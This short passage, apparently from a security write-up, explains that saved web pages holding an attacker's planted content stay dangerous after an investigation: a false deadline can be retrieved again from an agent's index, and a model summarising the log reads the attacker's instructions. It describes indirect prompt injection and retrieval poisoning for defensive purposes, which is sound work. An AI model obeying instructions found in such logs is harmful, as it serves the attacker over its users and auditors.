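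Saved pages also remain dangerous after the investigation ends. If the log feeds into the agent's index, a later search can retrieve the false deadline again. If an auditor asks an AI model to summarise the log, the model will read the attacker's instructions.
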